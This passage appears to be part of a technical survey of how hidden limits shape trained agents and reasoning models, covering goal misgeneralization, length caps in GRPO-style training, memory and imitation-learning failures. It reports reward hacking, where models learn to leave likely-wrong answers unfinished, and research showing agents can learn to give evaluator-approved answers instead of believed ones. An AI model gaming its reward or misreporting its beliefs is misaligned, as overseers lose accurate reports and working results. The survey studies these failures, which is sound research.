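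This is a serious objection, but Turner's essay mainly disputes the idea that agents will pursue reward itself, and it deals mainly with policy-gradient methods such as PPO. (According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees even about this and argues that a broad range of algorithms do make reward the target.) Turner still expects agents to pursue things that went together with reward, such as putting trash away. Turner also points out that selecting agents for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object, agents that seek red objects do equally well. This supports the third premise.

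Some of the evidence from CoinRun is more consistent with habits than with a single objective. PPO trains a policy and a value estimate together, and no single objective describes both in this agent. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, the value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the policy went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times the agent reached it.

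Other evidence suggests that the agents' choices reflect more than a collection of unrelated habits. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent and used the scores to predict choices between pairs they had held back. They correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object 89.73% of the time, although nothing in training required consistent preferences. Still, a general habit of approaching crosses would also produce consistent choices.

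Shah and colleagues avoid the issue by defining goals through behavior. An agent has a goal if it performs the corresponding task well in some setting, whether or not it represents the goal internally. Goal misgeneralization also requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal, meaning it could learn to do so with a little extra training. This requirement excludes agents that simply break down in new situations.

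Whether an agent is thrifty by habit or has thrift as an objective matters most when new ways to save appear. An agent that habitually refuses cheap jobs will keep refusing them, but one that values thrift may also take a slower route that uses less power, or leave a job half finished. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly distinguish shortcut policies, which they associate with Suau's work, from the shortcut reward functions behind goal misgeneralization.

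Language models raise the same difficulty. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way through small grids that it could see in full. When a key was useless because there was no door, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% without a key. Its moves alone don't show whether it is drawn to keys or expects a key to be useful because keys usually are in such puzzles. Similarly, a model that gives shorter answers after training under a length cap may prefer short answers, or it may expect a cap to still apply.

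### Ways a wrong objective can look right

Hubinger and colleagues classify wrong objectives by why they produce good behavior in training. They consider only agents that search through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the agent. The six-job agent needn't work this way, since it could apply its threshold without any search. They describe three main types:

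- **Proxy alignment:** the agent pursues something that went together with the intended objective. In the side-effect version, pursuing the substitute causes the intended result. A robot that wants to sweep dusty floors gets them clean, until it discovers the trick of tipping its dust back out. In the instrumental version, the intended result is a means to the substitute. A robot that wants dust in its bag cleans the floor because that is the easiest source, until it discovers the soil in a potted plant. More generally, some third factor may promote both objectives.
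- **Approximate alignment:** the agent's objective is an imperfect copy of the intended one, because its network can't represent the original exactly.
- **Suboptimality alignment:** the agent has a wrong objective but behaves well because of a mistake or limitation. A robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist might clean diligently because it believes that the dirt it collects is destroyed.

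Thrift is an example of side-effect alignment, because spending little keeps the agent within its budget. An agent that values time on the dock and can get it only by finishing its round would be instrumentally aligned.

Correcting the beliefs of a suboptimality-aligned agent can make it behave worse. If the last robot learned that the dirt it collects still exists, it would have no reason to keep cleaning. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a related point about agents that plan. A better model of the world usually helps an agent that was failing through incompetence, but it can make an agent with a wrong goal worse, because the agent plans more competently towards that goal.

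### Telling a wrong estimate from a wrong objective

One test is to tell the agent its true limit. Suppose the six-job agent has trained with a hidden budget of 3, and the designer now shows it the actual budget before each episode. The predictions are as follows:

| Explanation of the training behavior | Budget of 5 | Budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| It wrongly believed that its budget was still 3 | Accepts five jobs, for 20 points | Waits for the job worth 6 |
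| It values each unit saved at 3.5 points | Accepts three jobs, for 15 points | Waits for the job worth 6 |
| It has a fixed habit, or can't use the information | Accepts three jobs, for 15 points | Takes the first of the three best jobs, for 5 points on average |

When its budget is 1, the thrifty agent waits for the best job because it gains 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 from that job, compared with 1.5 or 0.5 from the next two. It therefore behaves perfectly under a tighter limit. A designer needs to test both tighter and looser limits, because testing only tighter ones would miss the agent's proxy objective, and with only looser ones the designer could mistake a habit for a preference for thrift.

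The test works only if the agent understands the display. A language model can read its budget when it is stated in a sentence, but a small network trained without a gauge won't have learned to use one. Training it with a gauge on the same jobs could change the objective the designer wants to identify. Teaching it to read the gauge on a different task is safer, though the skill may not carry over.

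Another test is to change the cue without changing the limit. For the robot that docks when the light fades, a tester could darken the room at noon. If the robot has no other way to tell the time, it will probably dock early under either explanation, so the result shows only that it relies on the light. The test is more informative if the robot also has an accurate clock that it knows how to use. If it still docks early, it wasn't just using the light to estimate the time, but it may be acting out of habit.

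Giving the robot control of the curtains could show whether docking in the dark is a habit or an objective. If the robot values being docked in the dark, it has a reason to close them. It has no such reason if it docks in the dark merely out of habit, or if it uses the light as a clock, since closing the curtains won't change when the owner comes home. Leaving them open is only weak evidence that the robot lacks the objective, because it may not know what closing them would do.

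Asking the agent what it believes about its limit is less reliable. Friedl and colleagues prove that rewarding answers only for matching an evaluator's best judgment can train an agent to give the answers the evaluator would approve rather than the ones the agent believes. This can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, as long as it would make some elsewhere.

Researchers can also look for the agent's estimate inside its network. Arghal and colleagues trained separate programs called probes to read a rough map of the grid and some of the planned moves from the model's internal activity. If the six-job agent refused the job worth 3 even though a similar probe showed that it had correctly registered a budget of 5, a wrong estimate would be an unlikely explanation. But a probe can find information that the agent doesn't use, so habit could still explain the refusal.

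In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. After training, its new partner always took a wrong order. The agent saw its rewards turn negative but kept following, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. This was close to telling the agent that its partner was wrong, since the negative rewards gave it the evidence it needed to correct its belief. But partners had always been right in training, so the agent may never have learned to use its rewards as a warning.

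## Length limits in the training of reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, often thousands of tokens of it, before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics. A correct final answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. The training software usually also stops every response at a fixed number of tokens, which the prompt doesn't mention. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, explain that the cap saves money, because the cost of training can grow with the square of the response length. A response that hits the cap has no final answer, so it scores 0 even if the model was one line away from the solution.

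The cap is a truncation, because the working could have continued, but the reward treats it as a termination. The usual correction, bootstrapping past the cutoff, needs a value estimate, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, doesn't have one. It samples a group of responses to the same question and gives each response the advantage

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

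Suppose the model writes eight responses to a question. Three finish with the right answer, two finish with a wrong one, and three hit the cap. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each right response gets an advantage of +1.29 and each of the other five gets −0.77. Training discourages the unfinished responses in the same way as the wrong ones.

### Why shorter responses earn more

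He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, work out what this reward encourages. Let T be the cap, |y| the length of a response and r its reward. Since r = 0 whenever |y| > T, the expected reward for a question is

E[r] = P(|y| ≤ T) × E[r given |y| ≤ T].

A model's average reward is its chance of finishing in time multiplied by the accuracy of its finished responses. If it finishes 60% of the time and gets 70% of its finished answers right, it averages 0.42 points. If it then learns to finish 90% of the time but gets only 60% of those answers right, it averages 0.54. Shortening responses raises the average reward whenever the chance of finishing grows by a larger factor than accuracy shrinks.

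When He and colleagues trained Skywork-OR1-Math-7B with a cap of about 8,000 tokens per response, the cap at first cut off about 40% of responses. Over the first 100 training steps, the average reward rose mainly because the model finished more often, while the accuracy of finished responses fell sharply. That accuracy began to improve only later, and only slightly.

The fall in accuracy could reflect a change in which questions the model finished rather than worse reasoning. Hard questions tend to need long answers, so at the start the finished responses probably came mostly from easy questions. As the model learned to finish harder ones, the average accuracy of finished responses could have dropped even if the model did no worse on any question. The published curves average over all questions, so they can't be used to separate the two effects.

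Models adapt to other caps in a similar way. In *PAEC* (2026), a cap of 3,072 tokens cut off about a tenth of responses at first and fewer as training went on.

### Penalizing, ignoring or warning

A designer can keep scoring unfinished responses as wrong, leave them out of the update, or start subtracting points shortly before the length limit. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses the last two methods. It trains Qwen2.5-32B, a model with no previous training in long reasoning, and tests it on AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition.

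Plain GRPO scored 30% on this test. Ignoring unfinished responses raised the score to 36%. After another change had brought it to 38%, a gradual penalty raised it to 41%. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then grows in a straight line to −1 at the hard cap of 20,480:

penalty = (16,384 − |y|) / 4,096.

*DAPO* gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and subtracts a penalty for excessive length. A right answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5 points, so it earns 0.5. A long right answer still earns more than a short wrong one, and the model gets a partial penalty before it reaches the length limit.

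These numbers come from adding one change after another, so they don't show what each would do alone. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the gain from the gradual penalty is worth slightly less than one extra problem.

He and colleagues tested two ways of ignoring unfinished responses and found that the details matter. Both set the advantage of an unfinished response to zero. One also leaves these responses out when it calculates the group's mean and standard deviation, while the other keeps them in. For the group of eight above, the advantages are:

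| Treatment of unfinished responses | Right | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as wrong | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Ignore, but keep in the group average | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Ignore, and leave out of the group average | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |

Under the last method, finished responses became more accurate, but the share of unfinished responses rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell. He and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking. Judging from the table, the method penalizes wrong answers more than before but doesn't penalize running past the cap, so the model does better by never finishing an answer it would probably get wrong. The method rewards only the second factor in the formula.

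When unfinished responses stay in the average, the advantages of the five finished responses add up to +2.32 rather than zero, so training still favors finishing. This fits the results, which fell between those of the other two methods.

With a 32K-token cap at test time, all three methods were equally accurate on AIME 2024. He et al. therefore kept scoring unfinished responses as wrong, which also meant the model needed much less compute to run. After training with the 8K cap, the model's average response at a 32K cap fell from about 12.5K tokens to 5.4K, with comparable accuracy. When they later raised the training cap, both length and accuracy increased again.

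Ignoring unfinished responses can also leave too little to learn from. In a training run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), so many good responses hit the cap that ignoring them discarded most of the batch, and learning stalled. The developers fixed this by raising the cap. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) ignores only a fixed proportion of unfinished responses, and only those that aren't stuck repeating themselves. Ignoring a larger proportion made responses lengthen faster and made performance peak earlier, but at a lower level.

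### Why the studies disagree

*DAPO* reports a clear benefit from ignoring unfinished responses, but He and colleagues report none. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, tested the choice at four stages of training, with a higher cap at each stage. Ignoring unfinished responses helped clearly at 8K and less at 16K, made almost no difference at 24K, and hurt at 32K.

The size of the last effect is uncertain. At 32K, the model that learned from unfinished responses scored 71.4% on AIME 2024, against 70.2% for the one that ignored them. The researchers put the standard deviation of a single score at about 0.7 points, so the 1.2-point gap could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger on a set of recent coding problems, at 48.0% against 45.1%.

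The trend makes sense if shorter and longer caps cut off different kinds of responses. *Part I* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025), a comparison of common training tricks, found that ignoring unfinished responses helped substantially with an 8K cap and little with a 20K cap. The 8K cap caught many responses that were long but still making progress, while the 20K cap more often caught responses that were repeating themselves or would never have ended. Penalizing unfinished responses therefore often punishes good reasoning at 8K, but at 20K it more often teaches the model something useful.

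The AceReason and Skywork results conflict at the same 8K cap, so cap length can't be the only factor. The shares of unfinished responses at the start were also similar, at about 30% and 40%. One possible reason for the conflict is that the AceReason team deliberately used fairly easy questions at this stage, so more of its unfinished responses may have been on course for a right answer. The projects also started from different models, and "ignoring" can mean either of the two methods in the table above.

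A cap that lowers accuracy at first can still help later. In the AceReason project, training with an 8K-token cap cut the average response from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 and lowered the score on AIME 2025 from 48.4% to 44.6%. But a model that then trained with a 16K cap reached 56.7%, while one that skipped the 8K stage reached 51.8%. The researchers suspect that the model learns to reason more compactly under the tight cap, which leaves it room for harder problems once the cap rises.

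### When the model keeps the cap

A token cap used in training can keep limiting a model after the developer removes it. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained three small models under fixed caps and then tested them with both more and fewer tokens. On AIME problems, Qwen3.5-4B trained with a 4K cap scored 34.8 percentage points higher than the original model when both had 4K tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both had 64K. With the 64K limit, the trained model used an average of 5K tokens, while the original used 27K.

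Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization. All 18 of their main training runs, across three models and two caps per model, showed the same reversal. Testing these models only at the training cap would have shown a large improvement.

They then varied the training of Qwen3.5-4B with an 8K cap. The table shows the change in AIME accuracy compared with the original model, in percentage points:

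| Change to training | Tested at 8K | Tested at 64K |
|---|---|---|
| None (unfinished responses score 0) | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Ignore unfinished responses | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Gradual penalty over the last 512 tokens | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Force an answer at the cap and score it | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Strong penalty for drifting from the original model | +23.2 | −8.6 |
| Easier questions, which rarely reach the cap | +11.6 | −6.8 |

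Each variation had only one training run, so small differences between rows mean little. But ignoring unfinished responses clearly didn't solve the problem. Even with those responses ignored, every response that earns a point is shorter than the cap, so training still rewards only short reasoning.

Forcing an answer removed most of the damage but also all of the benefit. The software closes the model's working at the cap and gives it up to 120 more tokens to answer, so the model has little reason to learn to finish on its own. The tests at 8K didn't force an answer, so the model lost points for relying on help it had always received in training.

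An experiment without reinforcement learning gives further evidence that unfinished reasoning, rather than short reasoning, causes the problem. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained the model to imitate its own correct responses of at most 4K tokens. Accuracy at 64K rose by 4.3 points when those responses had ended naturally. It fell by 38.4 points when the researchers had cut longer reasoning off at 4K and forced a correct answer, which taught the model to stop partway through.

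These results seem to contradict the Skywork finding that an 8K cap did no harm at 32K, but the starting models relied on long reasoning to very different degrees. Skywork's averaged about 12.5K tokens on AIME 2024, whereas Qwen3.5-4B averaged 27K on AIME problems and hit an 8K cap on 95% of them. A cap can do more harm to a model that gains more from long reasoning. Skywork's responses also grew longer once the cap rose in later stages, which suggests that the effect can be reversible. Zavidnyi and colleagues didn't test whether raising the cap would restore their models.

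Losing the ability to use more tokens is sometimes an acceptable trade. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model trained at 8K scored only 2.2 points lower than the original at 64K, and its average response fell from 11.2K tokens to 4.6K. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) deliberately uses a reward that is mathematically identical to a hidden cap, giving a response 1 point if it is correct and no longer than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Shorter responses are the goal there, rather than a side effect of a cap meant only to make training cheaper.

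The evidence doesn't settle whether the trained models have brevity as a proxy objective. Zavidnyi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model represents the cap or whether training just made short responses more likely. When they stated the available budget in the prompt, models that hadn't been trained on such statements largely ignored them. They also forced the 4K-trained model to continue by removing its answer and adding the word "Wait", up to four times. This didn't improve its AIME accuracy at 64K, which suggests that stopping too soon isn't its only problem. However, the model wrote only about 2,600 extra tokens, far fewer than the original model uses, so this was a weak test of what it could do with more tokens.

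### Training on many budgets

If the length cap varies, the model can't adapt to a single value. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, train a model called AnytimeReasoner to have a good answer ready whenever someone interrupts it, even though it doesn't know when that will be.

For each question, the model writes up to 8,000 tokens of working. The software then takes the first 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, and asks the model for a short answer based on each portion. The reward for the working is the average score of those answers, weighted by the probability of each budget:

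R = P₁r₁ + P₂r₂ + P₃r₃ + P₄r₄.

If the hidden limit is equally likely to fall at each of the four checkpoints, a model that finds the right answer after 3,500 tokens and keeps it has an expected reward of 0.75, while one that finds it after 7,000 has an expected reward of 0.25. Under an ordinary 8K cap, both would earn 1 if they finished in time. With the hidden limit, the chance that a model still running is cut off at the next checkpoint rises from 25% at the first to 33%, 50% and finally 100%, so a model can expect more reward if it reaches an answer early and then uses any remaining time to improve it.

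Qi and colleagues compared this with GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Average over 32 budgets up to 8,000 tokens | At 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| GRPO | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| AnytimeReasoner, largest budget only | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| AnytimeReasoner, four equally likely budgets | 46.0% | 52.5% |

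Varying the budget accounts for only 1.1 points of the 3-point gain over GRPO in the first column. The other 1.9 points come from changes that also help with a single fixed budget, such as separate training for the short answers. Preparing the model for interruptions barely reduced its performance at the full budget. None of the tests went beyond the largest training budget, since an additional experiment with a longer limit also used budgets up to that limit in training, so they don't show whether the model could use much more time than it had in training.

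A follow-up paper, *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (Rahman, Karim and colleagues, 2026), gives the model its budget as a numerical input to every layer of the network, which is budget augmentation. It also changes the budgets during training, shrinking them for groups of problems that the model has learned to solve. With 1,024 tokens, the model's accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems was 61.5%, compared with 58.2% for AnytimeReasoner. Adding the budget input and merging the separate training for working and answers gave 1.6 points of this gain, and adjusting the budgets during training gave another 0.6.

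These results deserve some caution because the gain on AIME is two extra problems out of 24, and the text describes a score of 61.5% as surpassing one of 62.4%.

### Stating the budget in the prompt

A language model can also read its budget in the prompt. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) train a reasoning model to control the length of its reasoning according to the length requested there. Qi and colleagues describe the method as shaping the reward so that the model aims for a shorter or fixed length. The model therefore learns from the reward what the number in the prompt means, which the models that ignored their stated budgets had not learned.

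To see what the model gains from this information, suppose it answers a problem correctly 50% of the time with 3K tokens of reasoning and 80% of the time with 12K. Its budget is either 4K or 16K tokens, with equal probability.

- If it can't see the budget and an unfinished response scores 0, it should always reason briefly, for an average of 50%. Long reasoning would average only 40%.
- If it can see the budget, it can match its reasoning to it and average 65%.
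- If it can't see the budget but the software asks for an answer at the cutoff, it may still average 65%. This works if the longer reasoning begins with the shorter one, so that an interruption at 4K finds an answer as good as the brief one.

In this example, changing what happens at the limit is as useful as revealing the limit. Revealing it is more useful when a good long solution starts differently from a good short one, for instance by exploring several methods before choosing one. A model that knows its budget can decide at the start which kind of solution to write.

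*Engagement Process* (2026) applies the idea to Qwen3-8B. Each training question comes with a time instruction in ordinary language, and the reward takes the budget into account. The comparison models train on the same questions under limits of 8,000 or 16,000 tokens, with rewards for correctness alone. The paper warns that a model that is highly accurate without a limit may be unable to adapt to one. Lamb and colleagues' experiments with agents showed that the reward matters as well as the instruction.

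### Practice in late 2026

In November 2026, Zavidnyi and colleagues described fixed caps as the usual setting for this kind of training, often below the length the model could otherwise use. Raising the cap in stages is an established variation that saves computing time. In one of He and colleagues' comparisons, starting at 8K and moving to 16K reached the same accuracy as using 16K throughout and saved about 100 hours over 1,000 steps.

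The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training recipe with two length limits, the shorter of which is 16,384 tokens in total. To keep ordinary answers concise, the developers also reduced the reward for correct responses that contained words such as "wait" and "hmm". The average number of these words in mathematics responses fell from 7.3 to 0.6. Because the penalty applies to words that signal long reasoning rather than to length itself, a model could also avoid it by reasoning just as long in different words.

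Public training recipes may not reflect what the leading labs do. *DAPO* stated in 2025 that OpenAI and DeepSeek had left key training details out of their reports, and a length cap is an easy detail to omit.

Some recent models, including ones from Qwen and DeepSeek, let users choose how much effort they put into reasoning. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that training with such a setting might prevent a model from internalizing a single length cap, because it could learn a different length for each setting. They haven't tested this. In the meantime, they recommend that developers report accuracy and response length at several budgets, including some well above the training cap.

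## What a memory of past observations fixes

The delivery robot described earlier, with four steps and a budget of two units, earns at most about 5.19 points if it has no memory. If it remembers how many times it has gone fast, it can earn 6 without seeing a gauge. Memory makes up for many hidden limits in this way, but not for a limit that leaves no trace in what the agent has seen or done. It also gives the agent new misleading patterns to learn during training.

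### Stacked screens and recurrent networks

The simplest memory is history stacking, which gives the agent its last few observations, and sometimes its actions, as input. The DQN agent of Mnih and colleagues (2015) played Atari games from the last four screens. One screen of Pong shows where the ball is, but the agent needs more than one to tell which way the ball is moving. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, looked through the 49 games in that work and couldn't find one that was still partially observable with four screens.

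A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and updates them with each observation, so it doesn't discard information after a fixed number of steps. Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of DQN with an LSTM and showed the network a single screen at a time. It still played well on Flickering Pong, where each screen goes blank with probability one half.

On nine ordinary games, the recurrent version had no systematic advantage over the version that used four stacked screens. The recurrent version scored 2,875 on Frostbite to the other's 519, but 3,269 to 6,923 on Beam Rider. After training on ordinary games, it lost less of its score than the stacked version when tested on flickering ones.

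Many newer agents use transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer can store a record of every step and retrieve any of these records later. Because storage grows with the length of the episode, designers often keep only a sliding window of recent steps or compress older steps into a summary.

### What the full history reveals

An agent's complete history of observations and actions is always Markov, even when its current observation isn't. This is close to true by definition, because there is no earlier history left that could improve the agent's predictions. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) starts from this standard principle.

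But the best possible prediction can still be a poor one. Suppose the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner flips a coin each morning to decide whether to come home at four or six. At three o'clock, even a robot that remembers the whole day can only give each time a 50% chance.

What memory recovers therefore depends on the kind of limit:

| Hidden limit | What the agent has to remember | What it can work out | What stays hidden |
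|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | The number of steps so far | The time remaining, because it learned the limit in training | Nothing |
| Varying deadline, announced at the start | The announcement and the number of steps | The time remaining | Nothing |
| Varying deadline, never announced | The number of steps | The time used | The deadline, until it arrives |
| Budget with visible costs | The sum of the costs | The amount used | The budget, unless it is fixed or announced |
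| Budget with invisible costs | Its actions and their circumstances | The amount used, if it has learned what each action costs | Costs that depend on something out of sight, and often the budget |

The Last Moment problem shows how much the announcement helps. Suppose the episode lasts two or three steps with equal probability. An agent that hears the length at the start and remembers it always jumps on the last step and earns 1 point. An agent that only counts steps can jump on the second or wait for the third, and averages 0.5 either way. An agent with neither the length nor a count does best by jumping with a probability of about 0.18 at each step, and averages 0.04.

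Remembering past observations can help with budgets too. Suppose that on half of all days a headwind makes going fast use two units of the delivery robot's budget instead of one. If the robot sees how much it uses, it can go fast once, check the amount used, and go fast again only on a calm day. It earns 6 points on calm days and 5 on windy ones, an average of 5.5. If it sees neither its usage nor the wind, it earns only 5, even with a perfect memory of its own actions.

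Even when the history contains the information the agent needs, the agent may not learn to extract it, as happened with the baselines with memory in Tennenholtz and colleagues' experiments.

### When the window is too short

An agent can't count very far using a window of recent observations. Suppose an agent in the Last Moment problem sees its last k observations, with blanks for the time before the episode began. As long as some blanks remain, it can tell how many steps have passed. From step k onwards, the window contains k identical views of state A, so the agent can't tell step k + 1 from step k + 5. Adding past actions to the window doesn't help, because they are all "stay".

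With a window of four, the best results are as follows:

| Length of episode | Best policy | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | Jump as soon as the window is full | 1 |
| 5 steps | Once the window is full, jump half the time | 0.25 |
| 6 steps or more | Never jump | 0 |

Making the window longer only delays its failure. Wang and colleagues sort the games in their benchmark by how far back the reward can depend on the past. A fixed window is enough for a version of Breakout with a disappearing ball, where only the last few steps matter, but not for CountRecall, where the agent has to keep counts over the whole episode. It also isn't enough for elapsed time and total spending, which accumulate over the whole episode.

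An agent without memory can still track time if it can move, by changing its position as time passes. The agents that timed an interval by shifting their gaze did this. A recurrent network can instead add 1 to an internal number at every step, although it still has to learn to do this in training.

### How history misleads

More history can make an agent do worse, because agents don't reliably learn in training what to ignore, even though they could in principle ignore the extra information. Wang and colleagues trained agents with seven types of memory on games where the current screen shows everything the agent needs. Older screens should have had almost no effect on the agents' value estimates, but screens from throughout the episode influenced them. One unfamiliar event could therefore disturb an agent's choices long afterwards. Suau and colleagues' maze agents had the opposite problem.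 Their input included recent observations, but they learned to ignore the signal they needed.

The best-documented failures come from imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's actions from recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recordings well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the imitator brakes. Causal confusion is this reliance on something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them.

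To test for it, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the imitator's input in five simple control tasks and video games. The imitators still predicted the expert's actions in new recordings almost perfectly, but they needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or never did. The same paper reproduces results from an earlier driving study. Imitators that saw the car's past path predicted the expert better than those that didn't (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but when driving, they went about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

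### Imitators that copy themselves

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, trace many of these failures to the shortcut of repeating the previous action. In a recording of an expert driver who waits at a red light and moves off when it turns green, this rule predicts every action correctly except the moving off. An imitator that learns the rule therefore never moves off. They call this the copycat problem, and it can arise even if the input doesn't include past actions, because two successive observations often reveal what the expert just did.

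They tested it on six simulated robots. The experts saw the full state, while the imitators saw only joint positions, without speeds or forces. The researchers then trained a separate network to predict each agent's next action from its previous nine. On all six robots, it predicted the imitator more accurately than the expert. On Hopper, for example, the mean squared error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Some HalfCheetah imitators never started moving.

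Predictable actions aren't proof of copying, since an imitator might simply smooth out noise in the expert's behavior. The remedy provides better evidence. Wen and colleagues trained a second network, an adversary, to guess the previous action from the imitator's internal representation, and trained the imitator to defeat it. The adversary also saw the correct next action, so the imitator had no reason to discard information that the two actions share. A further penalty limited how much information the representation could carry. With these changes, the imitators' actions became less predictable and their rewards rose on every robot:

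| Robot | One observation | Two observations | Two, with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

History helped on five of the six robots even without the remedy, so an agent can have a copycat problem without doing worse than it would with no memory.

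A follow-up, *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), explains when training leads a network to copy the previous action. Suppose the expert changes action in 1% of frames, so copying is wrong 1% of the time. If the best driving policy the network can learn disagrees with the expert in 3% of frames, copying has the lower error and training favors it. Counting each frame where the action changes five times raises the weighted error of copying to 5/104, or 4.8%. The driving policy then has the lower error, provided its mistakes aren't concentrated in those frames.

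The researchers applied this kind of weighting in a driving simulator. The table shows how often the car completed its route:

| Imitator | Speed shown | Speed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| History of frames | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| History, with extra weight on changes | 43.4% | 36.8% |

History added little useful information when the car could see its speed, and the shortcut made it harmful, but history helped overall when the speed was hidden, even with the shortcut.

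Other remedies change what the memory learns or test which inputs matter. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) trains the memory to predict the change in the expert's action instead of the action itself, so storing the previous action doesn't help. De Haan and colleagues train a single network that works with any subset of its inputs masked, then try different subsets in the environment and keep those that perform best. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) identifies misleading inputs by varying the system's starting state, which requires neither a reward nor further questions to the expert.

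The copycat problem is a particular risk with deadlines, because a good response to a deadline is often a single change of action. An expert cleaner works for an hour and then heads for the dock. An imitator that learns to repeat the previous action would predict nearly all of the expert's actions correctly and still be cleaning when the owner walks in. Reinforcement learning gives some protection, since an agent loses reward in training if it never docks.

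### Mistaking an action for evidence

An imitator with a memory can go wrong even if it has unlimited data and predicts the expert perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, but the imitator learns from recordings that don't show where the prize was.

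When the imitator watches the expert open box 1, it can correctly infer that the prize is there. When it has to act, it has no information and picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice like the expert's, it becomes certain that it has found the prize, though the true chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The mistake comes down to one factor in Bayes' rule. Let θ be the hidden variable, a an action and o the resulting observation. The two ways to update are

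- after an expert's action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)
- after the agent's own action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The factor P(a | θ) measures how strongly the action indicates θ. It belongs in the first formula because the expert knew θ. The agent chose its action without knowing θ, so only the result, not the action, carries information about θ.

In the second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should lower its estimated probability that machine 3 is best from 20% to about 8%. If it also counts its own choice as evidence, the estimate instead rises to 33%, because the factor of 6 for the choice outweighs the factor of ⅓ for the loss. In one run, an imitator that counted its own choices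 chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 plays and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. In all three published runs with the correct update, the imitator had mostly settled on machine 1 by the end.

The same thing could happen with a hidden deadline. Suppose an expert who knows the deadline hurries on 90% of steps when it is near and 10% when it is far away, and the two cases are equally common. An imitator that can't see the deadline hurries on its first step half the time. If it hurries and treats that as evidence about the deadline, it puts the chance of a near deadline at 90% and hurries on the next step with a probability of 82%. It may rush through the whole task because it happened to hurry on the first step.

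Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion is small when observations reveal the hidden variable and large when they don't. An unannounced deadline is a bad case because nothing the agent sees before the deadline corrects the mistake. They propose letting the agent act during training while an expert who knows the hidden variable shows what the right action would have been. Recordings alone can't provide this because they don't show what the expert would have done after the agent chose differently.

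Reinforcement learning usually avoids the problem because it treats the agent's actions as choices rather than as part of what the agent has to predict. Language models are more exposed to it because they learn to predict text by people who knew things that the text leaves out.

### How long a trained memory lasts

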